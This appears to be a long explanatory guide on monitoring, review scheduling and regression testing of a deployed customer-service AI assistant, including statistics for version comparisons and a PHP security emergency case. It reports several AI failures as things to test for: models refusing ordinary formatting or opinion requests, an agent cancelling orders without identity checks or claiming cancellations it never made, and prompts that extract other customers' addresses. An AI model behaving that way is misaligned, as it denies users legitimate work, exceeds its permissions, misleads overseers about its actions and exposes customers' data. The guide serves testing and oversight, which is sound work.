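| An incident | A customer receives someone else's address | Whether it has happened in other conversations |
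| A newly found weakness | Fraudsters share a prompt that extracts addresses | Whether the prompt works on this assistant |
| A change in law | Customers get longer to return goods | The policy document and the answer key |

For each event, the company also needs someone who will hear of it and has to report it. The company's lawyer is the obvious person for the returns law. For permissions, the company could stop any change from going live until the person responsible for the approval signs it off.

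Few of these events call for a complete review. After the change in the law, somebody has to correct the policy document and the answer key and rerun the questions about returns, which might take a morning. The new permission needs more work, because the January approval relied on the system being unable to take actions and on two people reading its conversations. Whoever reviews the permission should therefore ask what else has changed since January, and would learn that one of the two readers has left.

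### How long until a threshold is reached

Some safeguards work only while AI can't complete tasks above a certain length. Suppose a consultant tells a seller that breaking into its order system would take a skilled person 16 hours, and the seller decides that few fraudsters would bother. That decision is no longer sound once fraudsters have a model that can do the work for them.

Let H be the time horizon of the models that fraudsters can easily use, H* the length of task that the safeguard depends on, and d the doubling time in months. After m months the horizon will be H × 2^(m/d). Setting this equal to H* gives the time left:

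m = d × log₂(H* / H)

If H is four hours and H* is 16 hours, the horizon has to double twice. That takes 7.2 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and 14 months at the older figure of seven months.

The company should leave a much wider margin than this, because a model can complete some tasks well before its 50% horizon reaches them. With the slope implied by GPT-5's published horizons, a model with a four-hour horizon already succeeds on about a quarter of 16-hour tasks. If the company could accept at most a one-in-ten chance of success on those tasks, models passed that limit when their horizon was about one hour, which was roughly seven months ago at the faster doubling time. A fraudster whose model fails at one shop can also easily try another.

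Measurement error reduces the margin further. ErnestScribbler's check of METR's data allowed for the horizons being off by a factor of up to 2.3. If the true horizon is 9.2 hours instead of four, the company has 2.9 months left at the faster rate, not 7.2. Horizons also rise in jumps, because developers release models one at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 alone added about 1.3 doublings.

Finally, the company needs time to build something better. If that takes six months and horizons double every 3.6 months, the company has to start when the true horizon is about five hours. To also allow for a 2.3-fold measurement error, it has to start when the published horizon is about 2.2 hours, a point it has already passed in this example.

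### An interval that balances two costs

The company needs scheduled reviews to catch changes that nobody reports and no threshold picks up. More frequent reviews cost more money but leave faults in place for less time, and a simple calculation balances the two.

Let t be the time between reviews in years and c the cost of each one, so the company spends c/t a year on reviews. Harmful changes arrive r times a year, and each one costs the company L a year for as long as nobody notices it. A change is equally likely to arrive at any point between two reviews, so on average it lasts t/2 before the next review finds it, and costs Lt/2. The total for a year is:

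yearly cost = c/t + rLt/2

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is where the derivative, −c/t² + rL/2, equals zero:

t = √(2c / (rL))

Suppose, using invented figures, that a full review costs $20,000, two harmful changes arrive each year, and each costs the company $10,000 a week until somebody finds it. The best interval between reviews is then about ten weeks. If a review cost only $1,000, the best interval would be about 16 days.

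The company doesn't need to know these figures precisely. An interval twice as long or half as long as the best one raises the yearly cost by only 25%. Because of the square root, the company would have to misjudge L by a factor of four to get the interval that wrong.

Some assumptions matter more. The calculation assumes that a review finds every harmful change and that the company fixes it immediately. If each review found only half of the faults present, the average fault would last three times as long, and the best interval would fall from ten weeks to about six. The calculation also treats harm as a steady loss. That suits unnecessary discounts, but a wrong answer about a cracked hob could injure somebody the first time. For harm of that kind, the company should test before it allows the use, however often it reviews the system afterwards.

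### Whether constant review costs too much

Constant review takes staff away from other work and can disrupt the service. People who receive a report every week may also stop reading it. With the same invented figures, the cost of full reviews supports this objection:

| Full review every | Cost of reviews a year | Loss from unnoticed changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | $1,040,000 | $10,000 | $1,050,000 |
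| 10 weeks | $104,000 | $100,000 | $204,000 |
| Year | $20,000 | $520,000 | $540,000 |

Weekly full reviews would cost about five times as much as reviews every ten weeks, and nearly twice as much as one review a year. If reviews also disrupt the service, c should include the cost of that disruption, which makes the best interval longer.

But the objection applies much less to automated checks. The seller can use a program to ask the assistant the 400 questions overnight and score the answers, at a small fraction of the cost of a full review. Suppose such a check costs $1,000, including the time staff spend on false alarms, and finds 80% of harmful changes. The company would do best to run it about every 18 days and hold a full review about every five months to look for the changes it misses. The total would be about $132,000 a year, a third less than with full reviews alone. Even if the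 automated check found only half of the harmful changes, the total would be about $176,000.

The company can't drop the full reviews, because the 400 questions won't show that a reader has left or that the sales department has extended the hours. It can hold them less often if staff report such changes as they happen. If staff reported three quarters of the harmful changes immediately, r would fall from 2 to 0.5 for the rest, and the best interval between full reviews without automated checks would double to about 20 weeks.

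### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Sometimes an outside event forces a review within hours. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. Either flaw could let a stranger run programs on a server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that one of PHP's core developers had seen the first signs of the more serious flaw two years earlier. If a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave unfinished data behind and later treat it as valid. In 2024 the developers suspected that an attacker might exploit this, but they found no practical way to do it. Some of the fixes they considered would have broken existing programs, and the others would have required changes to many third-party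 extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus but couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and is moving the team towards majority decisions.

The security firm Calif took less than two weeks to overturn the belief that nobody could exploit the flaw. It began an audit on 30 July 2026, and on 11 August it reported an attack that could take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits AI with helping Calif develop the working attacks. The faulty code was more than a decade old by then. The foundation had no date or threshold for reviewing its 2024 judgement, though more capable AI models were a good reason to review it.

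PHP's developers had ten weeks to prepare the security fixes and gave the largest web hosts early access, while most other operators had about a day's notice. Redmond (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that the team scheduled the release for 14:00 UTC on 21 October but reserved the right to publish earlier if details leaked or attacks began. An ordinary company could schedule its own reviews the same way, by setting a date and naming the events that would bring it forward.

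Kelly (2026) reports in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that security agencies told organisations to install the fixes immediately or take their systems offline. Many couldn't act that quickly. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had worked. The appliance seller would have had the same trouble with its order system, because only the contractor knows what software the system runs on. An up-to-date list of that software would have saved most of a day.

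Attackers had already started. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and says mass activity began soon after the release. But Whittaker found on 30 October that the expected wave of mass hacks had not come, though many servers still lacked the fix. The two accounts are compatible if most attempts failed.

In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of a disaster doesn't show that it did, because the fast response may have prevented one. Whittaker thinks the early access for large hosts probably protected many servers, but that it was also lucky the flaws were hard to exploit. On 21 October, operators knew that the flaws were critical and that somebody had published a working attack, so installing the fix that day was reasonable, whatever happened afterwards.

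### When the hurried fix is the fault

Installing a fix quickly has its own risks. The security executive Yuval Itzchakov says in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing. They also change components that everything else depends on. Itzchakov's company sells security testing, but later events give his warning some support.

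On 17 November, an internal network at the US National Security Agency went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching that followed the PHP alert, after which some systems did "not come back up" as expected, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The agency said only that the network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance, which may be compatible with Clayton's account.

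A gradual rollout can also spread a fault that nobody notices for months. Microsoft traced its outage of 11 November partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. PHP spent ten weeks on its fix for PHP2Shell, but the fix was incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project patched seven further critical flaws in November, one of which came from that incomplete fix.

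Whether to test for another day before installing a fix depends on what could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one more day of testing has a 2% chance of catching a fault that would cost the seller $50,000. The extra day is then worth $1,000 on average. If there is a 0.5% chance that day of a successful attack costing $400,000, waiting costs $2,000 on average, and the seller should install the fix at once.

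A third option is for the seller to disconnect the assistant from the order system for a day and let it answer only questions about deliveries and returns policy while the contractor tests the fix. This helps only if attackers can't reach the order system another way. Customers would also have to phone about their orders. Once the fix is in, the company should rerun its automated checks straight away, because going back to the old version would restore the security flaw.

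### More weaknesses than anyone can review

Emergencies like this may become more common. Epoch AI researcher Luke Emberson reported in July that 21 notable organisations had disclosed about 1,500 software flaws of high or critical severity in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos. In April, Anthropic had announced that a preview of the model could find such flaws on its own, and that partner organisations were already using it to find and fix them.

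The timing suggests that AI caused much of the increase. But the count measures how many flaws people found and disclosed, not how many exist or how many attackers use. A flaw that its owner has found and fixed is less dangerous than one nobody has noticed. The Straits Times reports that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 73. The true number is probably higher, since some attacks go undetected.

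If harmful changes became 3.5 times as frequent for the appliance seller, its best interval between full reviews would shrink from ten weeks to about five and a half. The seller can't reopen its approval 50 times a day, and its own risk has probably grown less than 3.5-fold, because most of the disclosed flaws are in software it doesn't use.

PHP's maintainers faced a similar choice. Days after the emergency release, they left a third flaw to the next routine update because it required "a very unlikely combination" of settings, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*. Sorting reports also takes work. The PHP Foundation says its security team published 15 flaws between July and October and dealt with more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

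The seller could have a program compare each day's disclosures with the list of software it uses, and leave most matches for the monthly update. A critical flaw that anyone on the internet can reach should prompt a review the same day, even if nobody has reported an attack. A company that waited for public reports of attacks on PHP would have started its review at least four days after the attacks began.

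## Testing a new model version before adopting it

A new model version can beat the old one on public benchmarks and still break an application built on the old one. It may fail cases the old version got right, format its answers differently, or refuse requests the old version accepted. A deployer can find most of these faults by running its own cases on both versions before switching.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

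Suppose the appliance seller's assistant gets 352 of its 400 test questions right (88%) with the old model and 372 (93%) with the new one. The gain of 20 could come from correcting 32 old mistakes and making 12 new ones. Each of those 12 is a negative flip, a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of flips by the total number of cases, which gives 12/400, or 3%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 12/352, or 3.4%. The two rates differ more when the old model was weak. If it had got only 100 cases right, the same 12 flips would give a rate of 3% by the first method and 12% by the second.

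A small upgrade may carry more of this risk than a large one. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips where the overall gain was smaller, and rates above 60% in some updates. The highest rates may come from tasks such as summarising, where a slight drop in a similarity score can count as a flip.

It would help to know in advance which answers will flip from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in six updates of small open-weight models, including low confidence in the new answer and large shifts in probability between versions. No sign worked best for every task and update. The questions that flipped weren't simply the hardest ones for the old model, especially in programming. In one flip, a version of the model Qwen correctly answered that the blue whale is the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor answered that it is the howler monkey.

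Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points in one test, but the results were mixed because the old model gets some cases wrong that the new one gets right. Many of the signs also require access to a model's internal workings, which a company renting a hosted model doesn't have. Running the cases on both versions is still the most practical way to find the flips.

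### What changed in ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known study of changes between model versions, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest, but its lesson about output formats still holds. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as written and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

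Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the June version had only added text around its code, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt).

Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, tested the code again and found that GPT-4 had improved at these problems, with the share of correct programs rising from 52% to 70%. But any software that ran its answers without removing the extra text would have failed nine times in ten.

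The two sides also disagreed about a test that asked the models whether numbers were prime. The first version of the study used only primes, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". When Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, accuracy still fell from 84% for the March model to 51% for the June model. Both findings can be right, because Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen composites with no factor below 30, whereas most composites picked at random are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which the March model could probably spot.

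GPT-4 also refused more often in June than in March. The share of survey questions on which it gave an opinion fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, which would ruin an application for simulating opinion polls. It also directly answered fewer sensitive questions, down from 21% to 5%, a change many deployers would welcome.

On a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Negative flips (right answers that became wrong) therefore exceeded corrections (wrong answers that became right) by 4.2 points, and the two together made up at most 12.2% of the questions. So between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions were negative flips, and there may have been almost twice as many new mistakes as the fall in accuracy suggests.

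### What fixing a version protects against

When a developer announces a replacement for a model, the old and new versions are usually both available for a while, and deployers can choose when to switch. When the developer retires a version, deployers have to switch by a set date. If the developer changes a model without announcing it and keeps the same name, deployers can't choose when to switch.

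A deployer can keep using the same version of a model by requesting a dated snapshot instead of whichever version the developer currently recommends. Chen and colleagues found the 2023 fall from 52% to 10% by comparing two dated snapshots, although *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes it as happening without any version change. A company that had requested the March snapshot could therefore have avoided the fall until OpenAI withdrew that snapshot.

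Staying on a fixed model version only postpones the switch. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 30 September 2026, it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests to that model have failed since 30 November. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), an account from a company with more than a dozen products that use language models, puts the cycle of retirement and replacement at roughly 12 months.

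Switching to a new model version may take more than changing the model's name in the code. The latest version of Anthropic's interface rejects "temperature", a setting that programmers have long used to control how much a model's answers vary. An application that still sends it gets an error message instead of an answer.

Many programmers switch to a new model too late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. In a sample checked by hand, only 40% of the late replacements were repairs to live software, so the 82% is not the share of applications that broke. Some of the other late replacements may have been in projects that nobody was using. The search terms also included an error message that retired models return, which probably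 made late changes easier to find.

Some applications failed without anyone noticing at first. One that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time, because its error handling hid the fact that the model was no longer available. Only 4.5% of the programmers' notes on these changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, a fixed set of cases for finding what a change has made worse. Others may have run tests without mentioning them, but Kim found many more cases of programmers changing the model's name than of measuring the effects.

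A model can also change while its version stays the same. The provider may install different hardware or software, run a compressed copy of the model to save money, or alter hidden instructions. In August 2025, for example, faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The method sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over several requests. The researchers monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They detected changes at a rate of 2.2 per model per year at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes.

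At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents. However, only 23% of the models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. A shift in the probabilities also shows only that something changed, and the change may make no difference to customers. The appliance seller would learn more by running its own questions overnight.

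### A procedure for accepting or refusing a version

Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure for deployers that ends in a release gate, a rule that blocks a change until the new version achieves specified test results. The procedure starts with written requirements for the model's behaviour, each specific enough to test. For example, a tester can check whether the model "states the current returns period correctly", but "gives good answers about returns" is too vague.

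The deployer then groups its test cases by what could go wrong, runs each case several times, and compares each group's results with the threshold for that group. For a coding assistant, Chishti and colleagues suggest that more than 95% of complex database programs should pass their tests, all structured data should be in the correct format, and security tests should find no violations. They offer these figures as an example and have no evidence that they are the right ones.

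Separate thresholds matter because an average can hide a serious fault. If the new model discloses a customer's address in four of 400 cases, that lowers its overall score by one percentage point. A gain on delivery questions could easily offset the drop, but correct delivery dates don't make up for giving a customer's address to a fraudster.

If every group meets its threshold, the deployer can adopt the new version. Otherwise, the deployer has to repair the application or reject the version. A repair often means rewriting the prompt, because people tend to tailor prompts to a particular model. A deployer that rejects a new version because it does badly with the old prompt may be giving up a better model.

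*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a repair loop in which programmers run the tests, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes. Then they run a separate set of regression tests on the application's existing work, in case a repair has broken something else. The software company Tursio reports that its first migration took a couple of months and that this method cut the time to a couple of weeks. Some of that saving may have come from experience.

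Testing before adoption can't stop a silent update, because the new version is already serving customers by the time anyone tests it. The deployer can only notice quickly and switch to a fallback, such as another model or a member of staff. When a provider retires a version, the deployer can reject the proposed replacement but can't keep the old version, so it should start testing as soon as the notice arrives to leave time to try a second candidate.

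### Chishti and colleagues' trial

Chishti and colleagues tried the procedure on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts in three groups: login and password functions, checks on data that users enter, and structured output such as JSON, a format that other programs can read. They ran each prompt three to five times through Claude's website and examined the answers mostly by hand.

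The database and login functions stayed stable, but the structured output often changed. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 put extra information around its results. When a prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, but three later models returned it empty, citing security concerns. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, but a program expecting the old format would still have failed.

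The trial shows that grouped tests can reveal faults that an overall score would miss. It doesn't show that a gate reduces failures in real use, because no company used one to make a decision. The researchers chose their thresholds by intuition and described the faults through examples rather than a failure rate for each group. Some comparisons were between small and large models, and the website didn't let them fix an exact version.

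A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which Chishti and colleagues take as a sign of a silent change. But they also saw answers to the same prompt pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain the result. The trial leaves open the statistical question of how many runs are enough.

### What to put in the regression suite

The hardest part of the procedure is choosing the cases. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, draws on work on an assistant for clinical research software and proposes six kinds of risk:

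- factual errors and omissions
- harmful advice, or advice outside the assistant's role
- leaks of private data
- bias
- instability after a change
- deliberate misuse

Several of the proposed tests would suit other businesses. Testers can check for leaks by planting invented names and record numbers in the documents and then trying to extract them. They can check for bias by sending pairs of requests that differ only in a detail such as the person's age. They keep the most valuable cases in a frozen suite and rerun it after events such as a change of model or prompt template.

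A small prompt edit might need only part of the test suite, while a new supplier might require all of it and another round of attacks by testers. Zhou sets no thresholds, and nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations.

The tests should check what an answer does and allow its wording to vary. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) compared exact-match tests with tests of behaviour on agents whose skills changed over 300 updates. Rewording the cases lowered the pass rate by 26.2 points for exact-match tests but only 5.8 points for tests of behaviour. Old outputs can also contain mistakes. When the researchers deliberately recorded faulty outputs as correct, the tests blocked 31% of genuine fixes, and retiring outdated checks cut this to 8%.

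It may be worth measuring more than correctness. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared Python programs written by pairs of models, with ten attempts per model at each task. On 1,140 practical tasks, the share of programs with missing imports or declarations was 52 percentage points higher for GPT-4o than for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Imports load code that a program depends on, and without them it may not run. Correctness fell by 12 points on these tasks but rose by four on 164 algorithm problems. As with GPT-4 in 2023, part of the loss may have been easy to repair.

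The move from GPT-4o to the cheaper GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern. Correctness on the practical tasks rose by 11 points, but the new model's programs ran more slowly on 80% of the algorithm problems. A company that tested only for correct answers would have missed the slowdown.

Abbassi and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to mark programs written by another model. It caught only 40% of the incorrect ones. It also rated a retrained version of that model three points worse than the original, although running the programs showed that the retrained version was two points better. Newer models are probably better markers, but a deployer that uses one should compare its marks with a person's on a sample of cases. Deployers should use ordinary code to check results that can be verified directly, such as a date or an order number.

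### The appliance seller's release gate

Suppose the developer now gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the assistant's model. The seller collects 400 cases, some from the January test and some new ones on cracked hobs and cancellations, and runs each case five times on both the old and new versions. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Risk group | Test | Threshold | If the new version fails |
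|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery and returns | 200 customer questions, marked against current policy | 97% right | Repair the instructions |
| Damaged appliances | 40 questions about cracked hobs and similar faults | Every reply says to stop using the appliance and refers the customer to staff | Send these questions straight to staff |
| Privacy | 40 attempts to get another customer's address | No disclosures | Reject |
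| Discounts | 40 complaints from annoyed customers | No unauthorised offers | Repair, or block replies that offer discounts |
| Refund decisions | 40 past cases | Fewer errors than staff make on the same cases | Keep the ban |
| Cancellations | 40 requests, on a copy of the order system | No cancellation without an identity check and the customer's confirmation | Withdraw permission to cancel |

Only one failure in the table requires the seller to reject the new version outright. For failures in most of the other groups, the seller can narrow what the assistant does and still adopt the new version for everything else. After any repair, the seller should rerun all six groups of tests, because an instruction that stops the assistant from offering discounts might also stop it from explaining refunds.

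Testing the old version on the same cases as the new one shows whether the update caused a fault. If both versions of a seller's assistant disclose customers' addresses, rejecting the new one would not make customers safer, and the seller should cut off the assistant's access to addresses instead.

The seller can also count how often the new version takes a different kind of action. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposed framework for judging AI systems in use, define this measure of drift as:

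D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a customer's request, and g is the outcome each version of the system chooses, such as answering, declining, passing the case to staff or authorising an action. D is the share of requests whose outcome changes.

Suppose the outcome changes in 28 of the 400 cases, so D is 7%. In 14 cases, the new version passes a question to staff that the old version answered, and in 10 it answers a question that the old version passed to staff. In the other four, it cancels an order where the old version would have asked a member of staff. Staff need to read 28 conversations instead of 400, starting with those four.

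Some outcomes will differ by chance, so the seller should also compare two runs of the old version. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2023, using GPT-3.5's answers to survey questions. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, while 27% of answers differed between the March and June versions.

As Abbas and colleagues point out, a high D isn't necessarily bad, since the new outcomes may be better. D also doesn't measure changes in an answer's content. If the old version gave the right returns period and the new one gives the wrong one, both count as "answered" and D stays at zero, so the seller also needs to count negative flips like this one.

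### Testing what an agent does along the way

An assistant that can cancel orders may send a perfect final message after doing something wrong. "Your order has been cancelled" is the right reply if the customer asked to cancel and the order system shows the cancellation. But the assistant may have skipped the identity check or cancelled a second order. It may also have sent the message without cancelling anything.

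Testers have to examine an agent's whole sequence of steps, often called a trajectory. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that commercial tools already record these steps, but developers rarely turn their checks of those records into automated tests.

One such test, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), compares the agent's tool calls with those of an approved run and fails if the sequence differs. This is easy to automate but often too strict. A new version that checked the customer's identity before looking up the order, instead of afterwards, would fail despite being safer. The example also sets the temperature to zero to make runs more repeatable, but the latest version of Anthropic's interface no longer allows that setting.

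The seller would do better to test a few rules that every acceptable sequence must satisfy. The assistant must check the customer's identity and get confirmation before it cancels anything, and it must cancel only the order the customer named. The final message must also match what the order system shows.

Past conversations can supply many of the test cases. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes "mock replay", in which a new model works through a recorded case and receives the same tool results as the old one. Testers can then find the step where the two models' reasoning diverged, without touching a live system. The method works less well when the new model requests something the old one never looked up, because the recording contains no result for that request.

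For those cases, the seller needs the copy of its order system. After each test, a program can compare the copy's records with what they should contain. This would catch a second cancelled order even if the final message was convincing. If the new version handles 39 of the 40 requests properly but once cancels an order without checking who is asking, it has failed that group. The seller can still adopt it to answer questions and have staff cancel orders.

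## Telling a real change from chance

Most test results are less clear-cut than a cancellation made without an identity check. Suppose the appliance seller extends its test to 500 cases. The old version gets 450 right (90%) and the new one gets 460 (92%). The new version corrected 35 of the old one's mistakes but made 25 new ones. The seller needs to know whether the gain would probably recur on other questions before counting it as an improvement.

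### Two sources of chance

The 500 cases are only a sample of what customers might ask, and a different 500 could have favoured the old version. A model can also get the same prompt right once and wrong the next time. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed items in one run and eight in a second. It gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11 of the 18 items, even though the totals were close. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

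Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources:

variance of the average score = (V + S/K) / n

Here n is the number of cases and K is the number of times the model answers each one. V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between cases, and S measures how much its answers to the same case vary. Adding cases reduces both parts, but having the model answer each case more times reduces only the part containing S.

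Chishti and colleagues left open how many runs are enough. The formula partly answers this, because extra runs reduce the variance only slightly once S/K is small compared with V. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs per case cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

### Comparing the versions case by case

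The seller gave both versions the same questions, so it can compare them one case at a time. It scores a case +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old version is right, and 0 otherwise. The average, d, is (35 − 25)/500, or 0.02. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

SE = √[((35 + 25)/500 − d²) / 500] ≈ 0.0155

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true change could be anything from a loss of one percentage point to a gain of five.

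Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for both versions. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference. If the seller had tested each version on a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error would have been about 0.018, and matching the paired test would have taken about 680 questions per version. The gap can be much larger. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard and found that the usual unpaired formula typically required more than twice as many questions as the paired one.

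McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the cases on which one version is right and the other wrong. The other 440 carry no information about which version is better. If the two were equally good, each of the 60 disagreements would be like a coin toss, so the test compares the gap with the spread expected from 60 tosses:

z = (35 − 25) / √(35 + 25) ≈ 1.3

Significance at the usual 5% level requires a z-score of at least 1.96. Two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large about one time in five, or one in four by an exact calculation, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

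Someone should still read the 25 new failures. They may be scattered and harmless, or several may concern cracked hobs. Rerunning those cases would separate consistent failures from occasional ones. The seller should also rerun the 35 gains, because rerunning only the failures would bias the comparison in favour of the new version.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Kotawala gives the number of cases needed to detect a true difference of δ with 80% power, meaning that the test would find it four times out of five:

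N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the +1, −1 and 0 scores, about 0.12 in the example. For a two-point gain, N is about 2,350. With 500 cases, the seller would detect a real gain of that size only one time in four.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on how often the versions disagree. If they disagreed on 4% of cases instead of 12%, about 780 would be enough. In research on answering questions about long videos, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) calculates that comparisons on 200 questions could reliably detect gaps of eight to ten points, but published gains from one group of methods were between one and five points.

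Even large benchmarks can be too small to distinguish models with similar scores. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in its top ten fell short of the 80% standard. That number rose to six when the calculation allowed for questions on the same subject being related.

Running each case several times is often cheaper than writing new ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared question by question (a paired comparison), variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing reduces that to eight points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs reduces it to between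 two and four.

If half of the variance in the seller's test came from differences between answers to the same question, running every case five times would cut the number of cases needed from 2,350 to about 1,400. Five answers to one question are related, so running 500 cases five times gives less information than running 2,500 different cases. The same is true of five rewordings of a question. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for such links made the standard error three times as large. Many reported margins of error are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

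### Rare failures and repeated success

Suppose testers try 300 times to extract another customer's address and never succeed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean results, meaning no leaks, is (1 − p)^300. That chance is still 5% when p is 1%, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of about one in a hundred. In general, n clean trials can't rule out a rate of about 3/n. Even if all 40 privacy attempts in the seller's release gate were clean, they couldn't rule out a rate of about 7%. Ruling out one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials.

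These limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Sixty prompts run five times each provide less evidence than 300 different prompts. Fraudsters also look for a prompt that works and then reuse it, rather than choosing prompts at random.

An average can also hide how unreliable a system is over a series of tasks. A model that succeeds on 95% of single runs completes ten independent runs without a failure only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). To complete all ten 95% of the time, it has to succeed on about 99.5% of single runs.

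When a model attempts the same case ten times, the chance that all ten attempts succeed is usually higher than if the attempts were independent, because models tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given case. But Humanity's First Exam showed that even the best models are not fully consistent, so the seller should record how many cases the assistant gets right every time, as well as its average score.

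### Twelve weekly looks

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the seller runs such a test on fresh cases every week for 12 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If the seller instead tests all the cases accumulated so far each week, the chance is lower because the tests share data, but it is still well above 5%.

Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applied an ordinary test to a moving window of results after each new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing changed.

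The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests planned, so each of the 12 weekly tests uses a significance level of about 0.4%. This works only if the seller knows in advance how many times it will test. A sequential test lets the seller check the results after every case and stop once the evidence is strong enough.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the idea as a bet against the claim that nothing has improved. The seller starts with an imaginary dollar. Each time the versions disagree, it bets 20% of its money on the new version, multiplying the total by 1.2 if the new version is right and by 0.8 if the old one is. If the new version is no better, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The seller can therefore check as often as it likes and declare an improvement if the total reaches $20.

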